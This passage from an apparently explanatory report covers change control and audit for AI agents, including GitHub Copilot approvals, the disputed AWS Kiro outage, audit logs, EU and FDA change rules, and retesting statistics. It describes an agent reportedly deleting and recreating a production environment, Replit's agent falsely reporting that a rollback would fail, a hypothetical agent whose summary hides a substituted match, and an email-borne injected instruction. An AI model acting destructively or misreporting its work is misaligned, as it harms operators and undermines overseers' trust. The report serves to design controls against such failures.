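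GitHub's rule closes this loophole. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers that if a repository requires approvals, their own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it before anyone can merge it. GitHub's wording in May 2026 said more explicitly that the person who asked Copilot for the pull request could approve it, but someone else had to approve it too.

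The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, so an auditor should check the settings first. The rule also cannot ensure that the second reviewer is careful, so two developers might routinely approve the work of each other's agents with little scrutiny.

GitHub has another default that separates roles. Workflows, the automated jobs that test and release code, may have access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot submits edits, these jobs do not run until somebody inspects the edits and clicks a button. GitHub advises particular care if Copilot has edited the workflow files, since this could change what the jobs do with the secrets. Administrators can turn this protection off.

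### The AWS outage of December 2025

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows what can happen when an agent inherits a person's access and nobody else has to approve its changes. Amazon and the press disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that drew on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need the second person's approval that would normally have been required.

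Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says an engineer's role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change its settings.

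The two accounts also conflict on whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported one involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so a smaller internal incident remains possible.

Both accounts of the first outage can be true if the engineer had too much access and the agent used it to carry out a bad decision. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the same system, but this does not show that a person would have been as likely to do so. Amazon did tell reporters, however, that it had no evidence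 that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

For change control, it matters more that Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for production access after the outage, which it does not dispute. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the explanation of user error, but a second reviewer is a sensible remedy for user error too. The case also shows that "no more authority than the person it acts for" is only an upper limit. The agent reportedly had the same authority as the engineer, which was far more than its task needed.

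Amazon later had a similar dispute over outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting in March 2026. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. A company whose change records identify the agent behind each change can at least count how many incidents involved an agent.

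Some Amazon engineers now separate diagnosis from action. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses when an alarm goes off. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Since 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, requiring approval for the rest would interrupt it about 31 times per 1,000 calls. The engineer still relies on the agent's description of the fault, so her decision is less independent than it appears.

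### Can a second AI system be the independent reviewer?

Requiring a second person brings back the problem of too many changes for people to review. A second AI system could review the first one's work instead, and suppliers already offer this. GitHub announced in September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that administrators can let a Copilot approval count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and an approval lapses if anyone makes further edits.

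The case for AI review rests partly on cost and speed. GitHub estimates that a review uses between $0.05 and $5 of AI credits, depending on its depth, so reviewing the insurer's 600 changes a day would cost between $30 and $3,000 daily. An AI reviewer does not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. An AI reviewer can also have separate permissions that let it read and reject a change but not edit or release it, which makes it more independent, in that narrow sense, than the agent that ticked its own approval box.

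The independence of its judgement is much less certain. KPMG argues that people on a team check one another because they think differently, whereas a flaw in a model shared by several agents can affect all of them at once. That is plausible, but KPMG gives no measurements.

Suppose 2% of the insurer's 600 daily changes are bad. That is 12 a day, or 3,000 in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer that misses 10% of them lets through about 300 a year. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and misses 60%, about 1,800 get through. The same reviewer could still miss only 10% in a general test made up of other authors' mistakes, so the insurer should test it on real mistakes that its own agent has made.

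There is some indirect evidence of the problem. Separate AI reviewers missed the regressions in the Bun rewrite, though people might have missed them too. The identity-checking agents that Guda and colleagues describe are a clearer case of a shared error. They resolved about four in five applications on the same day, replacing manual work that had taken several days. But they consulted a document store that contained an out-of-date policy, so they systematically demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit found the error, whereas a second AI system that consulted the same store would probably have agreed with the first.

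A different model would help if the shared flaw is in the model, but not if both systems read the same wrong document, so the reviewer also needs its own sources and instructions. GitHub explains that Copilot's reviewer reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed edits. This makes new instructions easy to test, but it also lets the author of a change alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. The reviewer also skips some files, including those that list the outside software a program depends on. An administrator should keep the instruction files and the skipped files out of the set that Copilot may approve.

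Copilot may be able to approve its own agent's work. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. GitHub's description of the approval feature does not exclude these pull requests. An organisation that turns on both features should test whether one supplier's AI can both write a change and give the only approval for it.

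The PCI Council's point that an AI system cannot accept responsibility is a harder objection, because better testing does not resolve it. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review. Under SOC 2, a company could still argue that an AI approval is enough.

That argument is strongest if a named person decides beforehand which files the AI reviewer may approve, reviews a sample of its decisions and answers for the results. The insurer could reasonably do this for pages of help text. For supplier bank details, it should keep the human approver and use the AI review as an additional check, because the loss could be large and neither AI system has the evidence that the approver gets from the telephone call.

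### What the audit trail must contain

An auditor can check whether these roles were separate only if the records show who filled them. Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a good test, which is to pick a transaction at random and try to reconstruct it from start to finish across every system involved. Suppose the insurer now has the safeguards described above, and an auditor picks a later payment of $12,400 to Mill Lane Glass, a windscreen repairer that really has changed banks. The records need at least the following entries.

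| Entry | What to record | The payment to Mill Lane Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The task as the agent received it | Process invoice 8816 |
| Requester | The person or event that started the task, and every agent that passed it on | An email from the supplier, then the invoice agent |
| Authority | The permission or standing authorisation, with its limits | Accounts policy 14: agents may draft changes to bank details but not commit them |
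| Versions | The model, instructions and tool settings in use | Model release, instructions version 31, tool settings version 9 |
| Tool calls | The exact command and values, the account and the time | The supplier agent drafts the new bank details at 9:04 |
| Results | What each tool returned, including errors | Draft saved; invoice matches the repair order |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they saw | The clerk confirms by telephone at 11:20; the treasury manager releases the payment at 3:45 |
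| Blocked attempts | What the agent tried and which limit stopped it | At 9:02 the invoice agent tries to edit the supplier record, and the database refuses |

The auditor works backwards from the bank statement to the payment record, the treasury manager's release and then the clerk's confirmation. The auditor checks that the number the clerk called was on file before the email arrived, and that telephone records show the call. Staff records show that the clerk and the manager are different people. The access settings for that day show that neither the invoice agent nor the supplier agent could have committed the change.

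The payment was correct, but the blocked attempt at 9:02 is a finding. The invoice agent appears to have treated a sentence in an email as an instruction, and the database blocked the attempt only because somebody had set the permissions properly. A log of only successful actions would not have included the attempt. The agent's owner should find out whether it tries the same thing with other suppliers.

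All of these entries need the same case number. Guda and colleagues report that their deployment logged tool calls, but nobody could trace the logs to the applications they concerned. They also found that when several agents contributed to a decision, they had to record the messages between agents as well as each model's output. If the insurer had not recorded these messages, its auditor would see that the supplier agent drafted new bank details at 9:04, but not that an email prompted it to.

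Version numbers let the insurer search in the other direction. If it discovers that version 31 of the instructions was faulty, it can list every payment the agent handled under that version. Uniqus Consultech recommends keeping enough detail on each record to answer this kind of question. Without version numbers, the insurer would have to recheck every payment since the agent started work.

The software that runs the tools should write the log, and the agents should have no way to edit or delete it. The clocks on the different systems should agree, or an approval given before a payment might appear to come after it. Bank details and customer data in the log need the same protection as in the original systems, though the log often needs only a masked account number.

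An auditor should also test whether the agent's log is complete by comparing it with the database's own record of edits. If the database lists 412 edits by the supplier agent in October and the agent's log lists 409, somebody needs to explain the other three before the auditor draws a sample, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include changes that the log missed.

### Why the agent's own account is not the record

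The summary that an agent writes when it finishes a task is the model's own account of its work, and it can leave out what an auditor needs. Teams may be tempted to rely on it anyway because it is short, readable and already in the ticket. Uniqus Consultech makes a similar point about accounting, where an agent that prepares a reconciliation and then drafts the review memo is producing evidence about itself.

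An agent's report can be false, as when Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not recover his database. A report can also leave something out, which can be harder to notice because nothing in the text prompts the reader to check for it.

Suppose the insurer's payment agent cannot open the repair order for an invoice. It finds an older order from the same garage for a similar amount, matches the invoice to that one and reports "invoice matched and paid". The summary is arguably literally true, and only the log shows that the agent couldn't open the right order and used a different one. A manager or AI reviewer who saw only the summary would approve of the payment.

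The agent's summary is still useful as a claim to check against the log. Ordinary software can list every failed or blocked call in a run and attach the list to the ticket beside the summary. If the summary omits a failure on that list, a person should review the run before anyone closes the ticket.

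## Controlling changes to the agent itself

The insurer decided which actions its agent could take without approval after testing one model with one set of instructions, tools and permissions. If somebody introduces a mistake while rewording the instructions on a Monday morning and nobody notices until Friday evening, the mistake could affect 3,000 changes, assuming 50 copies of the agent each make 12 changes a day.

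If the database manager were still approving every change, she would have had many chances to spot the problem, though reviewers often miss them. Without her review, the insurer depends on its earlier judgement that the agent was fit for the work, and on whatever limits software enforces. That judgement can go out of date sooner than one about a script, because an agent may start to behave differently even when nobody at the insurer has edited anything.

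### Who can change an agent

| What changes | Who can change it | Would the insurer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The insurer's engineers or the supplier | Yes if its own engineers switch models; perhaps not if the supplier does |
| Instructions | Engineers, other staff with edit rights, or a supplier whose product adds its own text | Only if software keeps every version, and probably not for the supplier's text |
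| Tools | Engineers, or whoever runs the tool | Usually for a new tool; often not for new code behind an old one |
| Permissions | Administrators, including one who adds the agent's account to a group | Possibly not until the next access review |
| Memory | The agent, and anyone whose messages it saves | Rarely, unless somebody reads the saved notes |
| Data sources | Whoever edits the documents or tables the agent reads | Rarely, because few people think of these as part of the agent |

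A tool's operator can rewrite its code without changing its name. Guda and colleagues cite security research on "rug-pull" attacks, in which a tool's behaviour changes after an organisation comes to trust it. An honest update can do similar harm. If a tool that archives customer records starts deleting them after 30 days, the agent will keep using it as before.

Notes that an agent saves to memory can become outdated. The insurer's agent, for example, may have saved a note about how the billing export reads its columns. If engineers replace the billing system, the note becomes wrong but still enters the model's input. Memory also complicates rollback, because restoring last week's instructions doesn't remove the notes the agent saved while following this week's.

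Out-of-date documents misled the identity-checking agents that Guda and colleagues studied. IMDA reports a similar problem at Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, whose agent for answering security questionnaires gave inaccurate answers when it drew on expired documents. The company addressed this outside the agent by labelling each document with its version and expiry date, so that software could pass only current documents to the agent.

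CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds two kinds of change that a list of components leaves out. One is a change to safeguards, such as a looser filter on the agent's output. The other is a change in who oversees the system. If the database manager leaves and her replacement doesn't know the billing system, the checkpoint before release is weaker even though the software hasn't changed.

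A change to one system can also affect others. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses software that scores each patient's risk before surgery, and a separate system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The scoring software's supplier recalibrates the scores, making them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now receive scores outside the range its own supplier tested, so it could get worse even though nobody changed it. Similarly, if the insurer updates its invoice agent, it should retest the supplier and payment agents that receive the invoice agent's messages.

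### Updates from a supplier

In another of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a system for ranking job applicants. The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the rankings. The retailer has changed nothing, and might learn of the update only when recruiters notice odd results.

The law gives customers limited help. CERRE finds the EU AI Act "largely silent" on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The Act does require suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced fines for breaching this duty. But an agent that edits the insurer's databases is probably not high-risk, so the insurer has to rely on its contract.

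The contract should let the insurer stay on a fixed model version, require enough notice of changes for a retest, and specify when the old version will end. It should cover the supplier's own instructions and safeguards as well as the model. An insurer that stays on a fixed version may miss improvements and security fixes, and will still have to retest if the supplier withdraws that version.

If the supplier won't agree to this, the insurer can look for changes itself. It can log the version the service reports on each run, and give the agent the same 20 test tasks every night. If an unannounced update makes the agent fail 10% of these tasks, at least one failure will appear on about 88% of nights, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If the update makes it fail 1%, a failure will appear on only about 18% of nights. Nightly tests therefore catch large changes quickly but can miss small ones for days.

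### When to review, and how thoroughly

IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance what starts a review, and suggests four kinds of trigger:

- Technical triggers include a model update or a modified tool.
- Environmental triggers include a new business context. If the insurer buys a competitor, its agent will meet unfamiliar tables and customers.
- Performance triggers include odd behaviour and declining results.
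- Regulatory triggers are changes in what the organisation must comply with.

A record of edits to the agent would show only the technical triggers, so someone has to watch for the others, and the agent's owner is the natural choice.

Reviewing every change equally thoroughly would recreate the problem of too many approvals. IMDA suggests grading changes by risk, as does *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, part of AWS's technical guidance for customers who build agents.

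| Change | IMDA | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Small rewording of instructions | Minor; lighter review | Tier 1; automated tests only |
| Restructured instructions, or a new tool of a familiar kind | Tool changes can trigger a review, but the grade is left open | Tier 2; automated tests and a colleague's review |
| New model, or more autonomy | Material; may need a full governance review | Tier 3; automated tests, then approval from several people, including the technical lead and business owner |
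| New category of tool, or altered safeguards | Grade left open | Tier 3 |
| Change that affects high-stakes decisions | Critical; may need an immediate new risk assessment | No separate tier |

The AWS version is easier to apply because it names the approvers. It also puts automated tests before human review, so nobody reviews a change that has already failed. IMDA's version accounts better for the agent's purpose. Under the AWS tiers, restructured instructions get the same review whether the agent edits help pages or pays suppliers. The insurer could use AWS's tiers and move a change up one tier if it affects payments or customer records.

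Both schemes treat small wording changes as low risk. They often are, but the risk is hard to judge from the size of the edit. Voroshilov's simulated agent emailed ineligible people far more often when its instructions left out the conditions for receiving an email. Someone who deleted such conditions to shorten the text might well call it a minor refinement. AWS limits Tier 1 to edits that cannot materially alter behaviour, but nobody can be sure of that before testing. It would be sensible to assign any edit that adds, removes or rewords a limit to at least Tier 2.

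AWS also puts adjustments to logging in Tier 1. That seems too lenient for an agent that works without approvals, because the logs may be an auditor's only evidence of what it did. Neither scheme explicitly assigns a tier to widening the permissions on an existing tool. That change belongs in the top tier if it lets the agent alter anything it couldn't alter before.

When an approver is unavailable, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending others to a backup approver, whereas IMDA's default for an agent's own actions is to refuse them. Refusal is usually safer for changes to an agent too, since the old version can keep running while the new one waits. The exception is a change that fixes a dangerous fault, in which case the insurer can pause the agent.

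If a change passes review but quality later falls below a set threshold, AWS recommends rolling it back automatically, and testing the rollback every quarter. A rollback restores the agent but not the databases it has altered in the meantime.

### Medical devices and predetermined change control plans

If suppliers release new models every few months, the insurer may want to approve some updates in advance. Guda and colleagues point out that the April 2026 revision of US bank supervisors' guidance on managing models expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would otherwise be an obvious place to look for a method.

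Medical device regulation offers a more developed method. A manufacturer in the US normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a statute has let the agency authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain:

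1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing each one;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For example, a company whose software reads medical scans might plan to retrain it on new scans of the same type, or to accept images from another make of scanner. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

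In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. The modifications must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before testing. If a modification fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, it records the failure and does not release the modification. A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan itself, probably needs a new submission.

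The FDA also recommends comparing each modified device with both the previous version and the original. If the insurer accepts any update that scores no more than one percentage point below the previous version, an agent that began at 98% could fall to 88% after ten updates. Comparing each update with the original would reveal the decline.

The insurer could use the testing method with almost no changes. A plan might allow upgrading to the next release of the same model if the agent passes a fixed set of tests, its tools and permissions stay the same, and the old version remains available for a month. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve the plan, since the insurer has no regulator to do so.

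The description of modifications is harder to copy. A device manufacturer knows how it will retrain its own software, whereas the insurer may know little more about a new model than its name and the supplier's summary. An agent's work is also more varied than reading scans, so a test set can't cover it as fully. A plan of this kind therefore suits updates that don't change the agent's job or powers. It should not cover an increase in autonomy or a new tool that can alter production systems, because the insurer would be approving actions it hasn't examined.

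### Foreseen changes and substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" after that requires a new assessment, even if the same organisation goes on using the system.

CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The Digital Omnibus did not change this part of the article.

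A provider can therefore reduce its later work by anticipating more changes at the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. Providers are fairly free to make that choice, because under Article 43 they carry out the assessment themselves for systems in most of the listed high-risk areas. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it.

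A customer can also trigger the rule. If the retailer in CERRE's example reconfigures its recruitment system to assess existing staff for promotion, using attendance data the vendor never tested, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It then becomes the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. Routine retraining on recent applications, or a lower cut-off for the shortlist, is much harder to classify.

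The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. CERRE was still waiting for them in June 2026. It recommends that routine updates should not count as substantial modifications, but suggests regular checks on whether many small updates add up to one. Its corporate members would benefit from the first recommendation, though the second would add to their work.

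Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system already in use when the Act's rules take effect generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Adding agentic features after 2 December 2027 could therefore bring an older system in one of the listed high-risk areas under those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

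The central question in the EU approach, whether the original assessment foresaw the change, is also useful for agents. Most agents have no such assessment, because they aren't high-risk. CERRE makes this point about general-purpose systems, whose providers never had to define and assess one intended purpose. The insurer can fill the gap by writing its own baseline when it first authorises the agent. The baseline should state the agent's purpose, the versions tested, the test results and the changes the insurer expects.

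Even then, the agent's purpose can shift without any technical change. CERRE warns that a general-purpose agent may take on high-risk work it wasn't deployed for as part of a broader task. If a manager at the insurer asks a general office agent to fill a vacancy, for example, it may start ranking applicants. A review of the agent's settings would not reveal this, so the owner also needs to compare its recent tasks with the purpose in the baseline.

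### Retesting after a model update

Suppose the supplier releases a new model and the insurer runs its agent on test tasks before switching. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%.

For 300 clean runs, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 clean runs. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

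Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the action and how often the agent does it. If each of the insurer's 600 daily changes is a separate run, 1% means six bad changes a day, and 0.1% means about three in a five-day week. Either rate may be acceptable for help text, but three faulty billing scripts a week would not be.

The extra runs may be quick. If each takes five minutes and the insurer can run 50 at once, 3,000 take five hours. Checking them could take much longer, since a person who spends ten minutes on each would need 500 hours. Software can check results that are exactly right or wrong, such as whether the agent called the right tool, and IMDA notes that organisations often use another model for the rest. If the checker misses half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 2%.

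One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the insurer would need about 473 runs with only one failure to get back to 1%. Repeating the test until it comes out clean is misleading. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 300-run test about 5% of the time, but has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Adjusting the instructions until the agent passes the same 300 tasks is just as misleading. The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from development data for a similar reason.

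The bound applies only to work like the test tasks. Suppose 10% of the agent's live work involves month-end accounts, which the tests leave out, and the agent fails 20% of it. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, even if the agent passes all 300 tests. More runs of the same tests would tighten the bound, but it would still be wrong for the live work because the tests leave out month-end accounts.

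If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks done ten times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing on a given task, the insurer has learned about little more than 30 cases. With no failures in those cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. IMDA recommends both repeated runs, which reveal inconsistency, and varied data, which reveals tasks the agent can't do.

The best test tasks are a random sample of recent live requests, with personal data removed, run on a copy of the real systems. The insurer should add rare but serious cases, such as an email containing hidden instructions, and report those results separately. An attacker can choose the kind of email that works, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of this risk.

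A gradual release provides some evidence from live work. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, it first limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, with no connections to outside tool servers. The insurer could similarly move one of its 50 copies to the new model for a week. That would yield only about 60 changes, enough for a bound of about 5%, but the changes would be real, and a serious fault would affect one copy instead of 50.

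### Whether an authorisation stands, narrows or lapses

After any change, the agent's owner can decide what happens to its existing authorisations by taking these steps in order:

1. Compare the running agent with the baseline. If nobody can explain a difference, suspend the authorisations until somebody can.
2. Check whether the change adds a power or a purpose. No existing authorisation covers the addition, so software should block it until the insurer has assessed it as a new action.
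3. Try some forbidden actions from the agent's account. If a limit no longer works, any authorisation that relies on it lapses.
4. For each remaining authorisation, ask whether it depends on the model behaving well. If software caps the possible loss at an amount the insurer can accept, the authorisation can stand during the retest. Otherwise, keep the old version running or require approval for each action.
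5. Retest against a failure rate chosen beforehand for each kind of action. The authorisation stands for the kinds that pass and lapses for those that fail. If the insurer can't run a meaningful test, treat that as a failure.
6. Record the decision, the evidence, the new baseline and the name of the person who decided.

Suppose the supplier is about to withdraw the agent's current model, so the insurer can't go back to it if the new one has problems. The new model passes all 300 test runs on help text and all 3,000 on refunds. On changes to database structure it fails 2 runs in 300, so the true failure rate could be about 2%. The insurer lets the agent go on correcting help text and making refunds under the $5,000 daily cap. For changes to database structure, it narrows the authorisation so that the agent can make them on the test copy but needs the database manager's approval to apply them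 to production.

An authorisation should also expire after a set period, perhaps six months, even if nobody knows of any change to the agent, because some changes go unnoticed and small ones add up. If the owner hasn't renewed the authorisation by then, software should withdraw the permissions that depend on it.
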